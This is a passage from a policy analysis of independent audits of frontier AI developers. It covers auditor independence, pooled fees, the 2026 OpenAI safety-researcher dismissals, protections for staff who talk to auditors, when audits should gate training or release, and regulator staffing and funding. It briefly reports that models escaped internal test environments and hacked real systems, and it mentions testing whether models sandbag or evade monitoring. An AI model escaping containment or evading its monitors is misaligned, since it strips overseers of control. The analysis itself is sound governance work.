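The July text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives uses the first method. A developer chooses its compliance auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work. The Under Secretary would write further conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and require them to report their funding sources.

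These rules would stop a developer from paying extra for a pass, but an auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract. The rules also leave unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest. Kalkar and colleagues want to prohibit IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, just as Sarbanes-Oxley prohibits accounting firms from selling many services to the companies they audit. Such a ban could affect Accenture, a large consulting firm that Anthropic has chosen as a partner for embedded evaluation.

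Having the government assign auditors, as California's ASSURE Act would, removes auditors' fear of losing a client but gives officials more power. An administration in a dispute with a developer could assign it a hostile auditor, and auditors might try to please the officials who give them work. A random draw from a list of qualified auditors would address both problems if the list were long enough.

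Kalkar and colleagues prefer pooled fees. Every covered company would have to pay into a fund, and a fund manager not controlled by developers or IVOs would choose and pay the evaluators. IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans. A committee would reject unqualified bids, then choose by rotation or competition, without relying on price alone. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages, whatever it found, with no bonus for finding more failures.

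The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. If six developers each needed two $1 million assessments a year, the annual cost would be $12 million, and repeating a fifth of the assessments would add $2.4 million. Raising the money would be easier than finding a fund manager who could judge technical bids without depending on the industry for advice.

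A voluntary pool would be easier to start, but its funding would be less secure. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts, through a trust that began with $130 million. The trust, rather than Meta, pays the board members, but the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time. A law that made the fees compulsory would avoid this problem.

### Which audits should government run itself?

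Public evaluators have no clients to lose, but governments can't easily hire enough of them to do all the auditing. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, most of them American, to see how governments divide the work. Public bodies did more of the work themselves when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials help design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the security evidence under officials' supervision.

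Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in AI tests that concern critical risks or need access to a model's inner workings. An example would be a white-box test of whether a model could help design a biological weapon. Private firms could audit a developer's governance and security and run black-box tests, under government oversight. Companies in other industries already buy governance and security audits, so more firms know how to do them.

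This division is plausible, but the study describes how existing systems work and didn't measure which work best. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for the work. They propose funding it with public money and industry fees. AISI's Zero Energy test shows that a government institute can run a difficult evaluation.

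Congress could combine the methods by having government staff test for the most dangerous abilities and randomly assigned private auditors examine everything else. Each group might then notice the other's mistakes.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor will get much of its information from the company's own staff, no matter who chooses it. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The newspaper later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

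On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that it had fired the three employees for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found violations of clear policies. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what the information was.

The researchers disputed this, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had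 removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals might discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone for giving an evaluator secrets the evaluator wasn't allowed to see. It could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for telling an evaluator something embarrassing. Other employees can't tell which happened, so they may say less to the next auditor in either case.

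### Protecting auditors and the staff who talk to them

Auditors mainly need protection against a client that fires them for reporting bad news or withholds evidence. When a public company in the United States changes its financial auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's description. An AI law could easily copy this rule. It could also require an outsider's consent before a developer ends an audit contract early. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have similar protection because their contracts are with a trust, and independent trustees must agree before anyone ends one.

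Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes over access. The arbitrator could either order a company to hand over evidence or accept a less sensitive substitute. They would also let an auditor formally conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't pass the audit by hiding evidence.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give compliance auditors access to staff, as it would IVOs. Developers could still limit note-taking and copying and require auditors to read material on company premises. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could also report critical safety incidents to the government confidentially.

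Giving auditors access to staff is of little use if employees are afraid to answer questions. California's SB 53 protects people who manage the most serious safety risks at frontier developers when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. But it covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to outside auditors. An engineer who tells an auditor that a monitoring tool often breaks may have no protection under SB 53, especially if the problem is neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation.

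Lawmakers could protect employees who truthfully answer an authorized auditor's questions, even when the answers include trade secrets. The auditor would have to keep those secrets, and employees would have to use a secure channel for the most dangerous material, such as model weights or instructions for making a weapon. The protection would not cover someone who sent the same material to a journalist or a competitor. If a company dismissed an employee soon after an interview with an auditor, the law could require it to show an independent reviewer that it would have done so anyway. A company with valid grounds for the dismissal could then prove them without publishing the sensitive information, and other employees would have less reason to fear being interviewed.

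## Should an audit be required before development goes ahead?

Even an auditor with full access and frank witnesses may report too late, after the developer has released the model. Some proposals would therefore make the developer wait for the auditor's findings before going ahead. Whether that is sensible depends heavily on which step the developer has to delay.

### Four points at which a developer might have to wait

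A law could require an audit:

- before training, when the auditor can examine the company and its plans but has no model to test
- at checkpoints during training, using saved copies of the unfinished model
- before internal use, when employees want the finished model for coding or research
- before public release

A "pre-deployment audit" can mean either of the last two, since companies also deploy models internally.

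During 2026, Anthropic's proposals extended to earlier stages of AI development. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outsiders test powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release. By November, he also wanted to block the training of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

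| Proposal | When the check happens | Must the developer wait for a good result? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No fixed point | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Before release | No, the review is voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Before release | No, the evaluator can't block a release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | At least every six months | No, unless the government issues an emergency order |
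| ASSURE Act (California) | Before internal use and before release | The developer assesses its own model, and the state can issue emergency orders |
| Anthropic's June framework | Before release | The government could block the release |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Yes, a regulator must approve the release |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use and before release | Officials could block a release |
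| Amodei's November outline | Before training or release, above a capability threshold | Yes, until safety measures catch up |

None of these proposals would require an independent audit before every frontier training run. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts and contains no safety information. The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's June framework come closest to making an outside examination a condition of release.

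### Why an audit afterward may be too late

One argument for waiting for an audit is that some harms can't be undone. A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It is greatest when the decision-maker will soon learn something important, as a developer may from an audit.

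Some of the danger also comes before release. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. An audit just before public release can't prevent an escape during the developer's earlier tests. Even an audit before internal use might come too late, because the developer has to run some tests to have results to show the auditor. To prevent such escapes, someone would have to examine the test environment before the tests began. Thieves can also copy the weights before release, as soon as the model is worth stealing.

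Competition gives each developer a reason not to wait alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company with a three-month lead loses almost half of it by waiting six weeks alone, but the companies' order stays the same if they all wait. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the July employee statement on pacing. At least two leading companies therefore officially accept that they may need help to slow down together.

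Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without being legally required to. But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress. It had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and a competitor with less money might not wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard that Anthropic wants its rivals to copy "woefully inadequate".

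Developers can also refuse voluntary testing. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AISI would not get access to new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI still published tests of two OpenAI models in December, so OpenAI had not stopped cooperating altogether, but the institute could not count on access.

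An auditor also has more influence before a launch than after it. A developer that can't launch without a report has a strong reason to find missing documents quickly. Once the model is on sale, the developer loses little by being slow, and a serious fault may force it to switch off a product that customers rely on. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model the day after an IVO's report, and almost six months could pass before the next report unless the IVO or the government acted sooner.

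### Auditing a company before it trains a model

The obvious objection to an audit before training is that there is no model to test yet. Forecasts are a poor substitute for testing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers are turning to methods other than bigger initial training runs, such as having a model reason for longer when it answers. Even a perfect forecast of the initial run could therefore miss much of what the finished system can do.

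The best reply is that an auditor can examine the company at this stage instead of the model. Anthropic postponed its training run mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment work, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. An outsider can check much of this in advance. The auditor could stage a break-in to see whether a thief could reach where the weights will be stored. They could also ask who has the authority to stop the run and which test result would make them do it, since a company that can't answer isn't ready to train a dangerous model.

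Later checks could then concentrate on the model. A law with staged gates might work like this:

1. Once a year, an auditor examines the company's security, test environments and procedures for stopping a training run. A company that passes can start new runs that year.
2. During a run, testers try a short set of tasks on saved copies of the model. Training continues unless a score crosses a limit that the regulator set in advance.
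3. Before wide internal use, auditors test whether the finished model can hack into well-defended systems or get around the company's monitoring.
4. Before release, auditors attack the safeguards on the public version.

The annual check would rarely delay a particular model, and a model that scored low at the second stage could pass quickly through the next two.

Testing saved copies matters because stopping a run is expensive. If a developer rents 100,000 chips at an illustrative $2 an hour each, one idle day costs:

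100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million

The disadvantage of letting development continue during an audit is that the results describe an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. A regulator could allow for this by setting the capability limit somewhat below the level it considers dangerous.

Staged gates would also make "pacing" less vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will probably try to control the speed of AI development soon, but complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. He warns that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers create AIs above a specified capability level. The second gate fits that definition best, because it responds to capability while the developer can still stop.

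### Weak tests and false confidence

Critics can also object that the science isn't ready. Among other gaps, the Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward recursive self-improvement.

Amodei once had similar doubts. His June essay mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they have become hard to manage. He writes that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created low-value paperwork and missed the most important risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure rules first. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests. Singer and colleagues describe the same dilemma and value California's disclosure law partly because it produces evidence for later rules.

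If required audits at first covered only dangers that testers can already measure, such as hacking, they would leave out loss of control, one of the main reasons people want development to wait for an audit. Until better tests for that risk exist, auditors would have to judge it mostly by whether the company can notice and stop a misbehaving model.

A pass can even do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose 1 percent of models are dangerous, and an audit stops half of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. Among models that pass, the share that are dangerous is:

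(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.5 percent

The audit has cut the risk roughly in half, but a developer that relaxed its monitoring because it passed could easily double it again. The law can reduce this danger by keeping every monitoring duty in force whatever the auditor finds, though it can't stop customers from treating a certificate as a guarantee.

### Scarce auditors and outsiders' access

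Even a good test needs qualified people to run it. If six developers each produced four important models a year, and each audit took one team six weeks, three teams working 48 weeks a year could do the 144 team-weeks of work. Auditing each model for that long at all four points would take twelve teams, and there may not be enough qualified people to staff them.

Staged gates help because only models with worrying results need a long examination. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests government assessment as another option, arguing that with only about five leading companies to assess, the government might work faster and more independently than a private auditing industry that does not exist yet.

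The institute also compares these duties to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. If auditors were scarce, established companies might book them a year ahead and leave the newcomer waiting behind them. Congress could reserve some auditing capacity for first-time developers, but that would lengthen the wait for everyone else.

More audits also give more outsiders access to developers' secrets. A spy who couldn't get a job at a frontier developer might get one at its auditor. This risk is greatest for audits during training and before internal use, when the model may be the most advanced in the world and few employees have access to it. Having auditors work on the developer's computers lowers the risk. Johnson reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators already include METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, so some companies will face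 this risk even without a law requiring audits.

### Delay and rivals abroad

Waiting for an audit can hurt people who would have used the new model. Hospitals and software companies may have to keep using an older model that makes more mistakes and may have worse safeguards. In drug regulation, Amodei says a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. He wants to shorten that time because he expects AI to produce more promising drugs than regulators can handle. An AI regulator could fall behind in the same way.

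Foreign developers may also keep going while American ones wait. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. How much a shorter wait would reduce the American lead depends on when it happens. Suppose American companies are 17 weeks ahead, about the four-month gap between the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and the best closed models on short hacking tasks. If developers hold each new model for six weeks before release while they train the next one, every release comes six weeks late, and the lead shrinks once, to 11 weeks.

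Waits before training or internal use can add up. If developers need each model's help to build the next one, the waits would total 18 weeks over three generations, more than American developers' whole lead. Some foreign developers also learn from the outputs of American models, so later releases would slow them too. Still, the risk to the lead is a reason for lawmakers to keep the early checks short.

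Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument is a good reply to anyone who opposes a wait of a few weeks, but it wouldn't justify a year-long review.

### How long models waited in 2026

Four cases from 2026 give some idea of how long a wait might be:

| Model | What had to wait | Who decided | Length |
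|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Public access, after release | Commerce Department | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Wide release | OpenAI, at the administration's request | 12 days |
| Anthropic's next model | Start of training | Anthropic | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic models that advance the frontier | Use in research on more capable models | Anthropic | 14 days for each model, as an experiment |

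Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Lotz and Ortutay both report that the delay applies to training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models until it improves the software that detects misuse. Anthropic also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It has therefore voluntarily held models back at three of the four points where a law could require an audit.

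The two government delays were short but disorderly. According to *AI #173*, a newsletter from June 2026, the administration said it had acted because of a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon had reported, and Anthropic then flew staff to Washington to negotiate. In late July the government was close to finalizing its voluntary review process, but companies still didn't know exactly how it would work or which models it covered (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

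None of these delays involved an independent audit against a public standard. They show that leading developers can survive waits of two to six weeks, but not that an auditor can do good work in that time. Brundage and colleagues expect even their most limited kind of audit to take a few weeks to a few months, so the 45 days in Senator Warner's proposal would allow only a fairly basic one.

Auditors can shorten the wait considerably by preparing early. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke through it in about 15 hours. If auditors build their tests and study the company before a model is ready, the developer only has to wait for the final tests and any repairs.

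### A simple model of whether to wait

A short calculation can show what the decision depends on. Holding a model back for an audit is worth the cost when:

p × s × H > D + (1 − p) × f × V

The symbols mean:

- p: the chance that the model will cause a disaster if the developer goes ahead without the audit
- s: the chance that the audit prevents that disaster
- H: the cost of the disaster
- D: the cost of the delay
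- f: the chance that the auditor wrongly stops a safe model
- V: the value lost when that happens

The left side is the harm the audit can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss from waiting plus the expected loss from a false alarm.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let p be 1 percent, s 50 percent, H $1 trillion, D $2 billion, f 5 percent and V $20 billion. The two sides are:

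expected harm prevented: 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

expected cost: $2 billion + 0.99 × 0.05 × $20 billion ≈ $3 billion

The developer should wait for the audit. But if the audit has only a 20 percent chance of preventing the disaster, the first figure falls to $2 billion and the developer should go ahead without it. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 30 percent.

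The value of s can be low even when the auditor is good, because s counts only the disasters that the audit would prevent and the developer's own checks would miss. If an auditor can prevent half of all disasters, but the developer would have prevented three-fifths of those anyway, s is 20 percent. An audit is therefore most valuable at a careless company, and a law that covers every developer will sometimes delay a careful one for little benefit.

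The model can also suggest how long to wait. Suppose the $2 billion is the cost of four weeks, or $500 million a week. At 50 percent, the audit is worth a delay of up to about eight weeks:

($5 billion − $1 billion) ÷ $0.5 billion = 8

At 20 percent, the limit is about two weeks. A longer audit will usually find more, so a regulator would have to judge whether each extra week raises s enough to justify the delay.

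The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. An audit would be less useful if a competitor's AI system caused the same disaster while the first developer waited. It would be more useful if developers were more careful because they expected an audit, even if the auditor never stopped a system. The model also omits leaks through auditors and the false confidence that a pass can create. It treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion, although many people would pay extra to avoid the larger disaster. The value of p is also mostly guesswork. With s at 50 percent, waiting stops being worthwhile if p is below about 0.6 percent, and experts' estimates of p could easily differ by more than that.

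### Letting the audit run after release

The calculation compares waiting for an audit with having no audit. A law could also let the developer release the model during the audit and withdraw it if the auditor finds a serious problem.

How well this works depends on whether the developer can really withdraw the model. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, because they ran on computers it could control. Suppose an audit takes six weeks, and the risk from such a model is spread evenly over a year. Waiting for the audit then prevents only the harm that would occur in the first six weeks:

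6 ÷ 52 × $5 billion ≈ $0.6 billion

A six-week delay at $500 million a week would cost $3 billion, so the audit should run alongside the release if the developer keeps the weights private. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't get them back when an auditor finds a problem six weeks later. The full $5 billion is then at stake, which is more than the roughly $4 billion cost of the delay and possible false alarms, so it is worth waiting for the audit.

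In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, calls for an "independent crash test" of AI models. But car safety rules differ on whether outside approval must come before sale. The European Union requires official approval before a new type of car goes on sale. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government relies on later checks and recalls, which work tolerably for cars because owners can bring them back to a garage.

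A model that the developer can switch off can still cause harm as permanent as the harm from published weights. It might help someone design a virus in its first week, or copy itself to computers outside the company. The case for a compulsory wait is therefore strongest for open weights, and for models whose early tests suggest they could cause permanent harm during internal use or soon after release. For other models, an audit that continues after launch would probably provide most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

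## Staff and money for the regulator

Private auditors can do much of the testing, but officials have to license the auditors, read their reports and decide whether to act on them. To judge an audit well, some of those officials must be able to do one themselves. The government therefore has to hire people whom AI companies also want and find a dependable way to pay them.

### The people a regulator needs

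The regulator needs machine learning engineers to build the tests and notice when a model is cheating or holding back, and specialists in computer security, biology and chemistry to judge whether a result would matter outside the test. It also needs auditors who can trace decisions through company records, lawyers who can write rules and defend them in court, and investigators who can reconstruct an accident. It needs good security staff to protect the company secrets it collects.

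For some tests, skilled staff cost far more than computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on AISI's Zero Energy network cost roughly $2,000 in total, but the network took five months of skilled work to build. Computing would cost much more if the regulator fine-tuned copies of a model to bring out hidden abilities.

### Government pay and company pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional staff in the US government, capped salaries at $197,200 in 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than seven times that cap. The average includes people who don't do research, and the most sought-after researchers can earn many times more.

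In Britain, AISI advertised technical jobs in 2025 for up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), including a special allowance. It has still recruited from the leading companies, hiring its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Some people accept a large pay cut to do public work, or to test models from several companies instead of one. A regulator can build a good small team from such people, but it may struggle to staff a large one.

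Recruits who own shares in AI companies pose a further problem. US criminal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer who joined the government with OpenAI stock would have to sell it or stay out of decisions about OpenAI. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Selling will be easier for former Anthropic employees now that the company has gone public, although staff of newly listed companies often have to wait some months first.

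### CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office

The three best-known public bodies for frontier AI differ greatly in size and power:

| Body | Staff | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | A few dozen at most in 2025 | $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2024 | None of its own, so it tests by agreement |
| AISI (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year (almost $90 million) | None of its own, so it tests by agreement |
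| AI Office (European Union) | More than 125 in 2025 | €46.5 million to start with | Can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine |

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In 2026 it also lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. Departures hurt a small office badly. If three people in a team of thirty know how to test for biological risks and two leave, the office may have to stop those tests until it replaces them.

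AISI's first director, Oliver Ilott, has also left, and Henry de Zoete now runs the institute. But AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it can lose a few specialists and continue its work.

The EU figure overstates the AI Office's strength, because many of its staff promote AI in Europe or work on parts of the AI Act that don't cover frontier models. The office hired many technical specialists on temporary contracts, usually limited to six years. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act, left the Commission in 2024.

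Stein and colleagues thought a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees. CAISI would have to grow many times over to reach that number.

### Special pay authority

Congress can let an agency ignore the normal pay scale for people who are hard to hire. It has already done this for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that houses CAISI, which may appoint up to 15 technical experts under special rules. The 2026 bills on CAISI would cap pay for such experts at the Vice President's official salary, which was about $290,000 in 2025.

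That is still less than a fifth of OpenAI's average stock award. Special pay won't attract people who mainly want money, but it reduces the financial sacrifice for those who would like to work in government and have a mortgage.

Financial regulators have broader freedom to set pay. Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay scales in 1989 and gave the SEC similar freedom in 2002, because these agencies were losing staff to the firms they oversaw. An AI regulator with this freedom could raise pay for lawyers, investigators and managers as well as a few top engineers.

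### Borrowed staff and cooling-off periods

A US law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows secondments, in which an employee works for another organization for a fixed time and then returns. Federal agencies can borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for two years, with a possible extension to four, and the home employer can continue to pay the salary. Private companies can't lend staff under this law, but the Trump administration opened another route in December 2025 with the US Tech Force. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms, and its partners include OpenAI and Nvidia.

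An engineer on loan from a developer brings current knowledge that a career official may lack. But an engineer who will return to OpenAI next year has a reason not to embarrass it, and assigning her to examine Anthropic instead could expose Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI. The regulator could have company engineers build general testing tools and let only permanent staff and academics examine particular developers.

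Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave. Under US law, a former official can never represent a company before the government on a specific case she handled, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. Neither rule prevents an official from taking a job at the company. A stricter rule bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank for a year after she leaves if she had lead responsibility for it during at least two of her last twelve months in the job.

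Congress could apply the same rule to government evaluators stationed inside AI companies, barring them from joining the company they had examined but letting them join others. This narrow ban is easier to defend than a ban on the whole industry, because SEC lawyers who hoped for private jobs seem to have worked harder rather than more leniently. The agency could also keep paying departing evaluators during the year, which would cost $2.9 million for ten people at $290,000 each.

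### Boeing's employees as the FAA's delegates

A regulator without enough staff can also have a company's own employees act on the regulator's behalf. For decades, the FAA has authorized manufacturers to choose employees who check designs and test results for the agency while the manufacturer continues to pay them. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this program, or about 33 for each official.

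The House Transportation Committee described the consequences in its 2020 report on the aircraft. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of these employees reported possible undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they complained.

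Delegation wasn't the only cause of the crashes. The two technical pilots who misled the FAA could have deceived a larger agency too, and commercial flying became much safer over the decades that the FAA used delegates. The FAA also had few alternatives. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

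Congress therefore kept the system but tightened it in 2020. The FAA must now approve each delegate and assign its own advisers to them, and the law forbids managers to interfere with the delegates' work. In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume part of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

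The FAA could take the work back because it employed people who knew how to do it. An AI regulator with thirty technical staff couldn't easily do the same. Its delegates might also own shares whose value depended on the next launch, which would put them under more pressure than most Boeing engineers faced. The internal teams companies are forming under the White House accord would become delegates if Congress gave them official duties. They could reasonably confirm routine matters, such as whether staff had completed every test on a list. Government employees should examine anything new, since the new software was the part of the 737 MAX that most needed independent scrutiny.

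### Annual appropriations

Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorization law permits the agency to spend up to a certain amount, and a separate appropriation, usually passed every year, provides the money. Congress can authorize $100 million and then appropriate $10 million or nothing.

An agency funded by the legislature doesn't depend on the companies it oversees for money, and elected politicians have to defend what it spends. But they can weaken a law without repealing it, by cutting the budget of the agency that enforces it. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2020 that Congress had cut the budget of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, by about a fifth after inflation since 2010. The IRS lost more than a fifth of its staff, and the share of individual tax returns it audited fell by almost half.

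Annual funding can also influence particular decisions. A senator whose state is home to a large AI developer could threaten the regulator's budget after an unfavorable ruling, and officials might then avoid another dispute. Funding can also lapse when nobody is targeting the regulator. During the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, many federal employees couldn't work because Congress had not agreed on a budget. In another shutdown, the regulator's staff might be unable to work while AI developers presumably continued training their models.

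Congress can reduce these problems by letting an agency carry unspent money over from year to year. Reserves would help an AI regulator get through a short shutdown or keep a long test going, but they wouldn't protect it from a hostile majority for long.

### Fees for each application

Many regulators charge companies for reviewing their applications. The NRC, which oversees nuclear plants, has recovered about 85 percent of its budget from fees in recent years. Some of these fees are annual charges of about $5 million for each operating reactor, and others are hourly charges for specific work. At roughly $320 an hour, a review that takes 50,000 staff hours costs the applicant $16 million.

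In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC, which charges applicants by the hour, of dragging out reviews in a way that maximized its fees. The hourly fee gives the agency less incentive to work slowly than it might seem, because Congress sets its total budget. When one applicant pays for more hours, the agency has no more to spend, and other companies' annual charges fall. But officials bear none of the cost of a long review, and a start-up that has to pay for it may give up.

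There is little direct evidence on whether the NRC's fees changed its speed or safety. The agency has had to recover all or most of its budget from the industry since the early 1990s, so there is no recent period without fees for comparison. Congress has cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half, but the lower rate took effect only in October 2025.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency promised faster reviews in return. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical trial data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Industry fees now cover about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

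In *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), the Government Accountability Office found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose slightly, from about 3.1 percent before user fees to 3.5 percent after. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

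*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while additional safety problems caused the loss of at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, it suggests that the deadlines did more harm than the fees, since companies paid the same fee for drugs that officials had time to examine properly.

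The industry also gains influence when the fees come up for renewal. The FDA's power to charge them expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with drug companies. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would have to lay off many reviewers. The law lets the FDA collect fees only if appropriations stay above a minimum, to stop Congress from replacing public money with fees.

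Fees for each application would suit AI poorly as the main source of money, because there are so few applicants. If six developers each submitted four models a year, a regulator that needed $100 million would have to charge:

$100 million ÷ 24 ≈ $4.2 million per model

This fee is close to the FDA's and small compared with the cost of a frontier model. But if the companies released two models each the next year, the regulator's income would fall to $50 million. It couldn't dismiss half its biologists and expect to rehire them a year later. Officials might also hesitate to discourage new models if their jobs depended on a steady supply of them.

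### Industry levies

A levy avoids these swings because every covered company pays each year, even if it releases nothing. The board that inspects American audit firms gets most of its money this way from public companies. Its income is steady, but the SEC, which must approve its budget, cut that budget by about 9 percent for 2026. A government can therefore reduce a levy without asking Congress if the law gives it that power.

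Another danger is that a regulator comes to depend on one large company's fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15 percent of them. Senate investigators reported in 2011 that the agency's examiners had found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the agency had done little about them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The agency's leaders also believed in a cooperative style of regulation, so fees weren't the only reason for their leniency.

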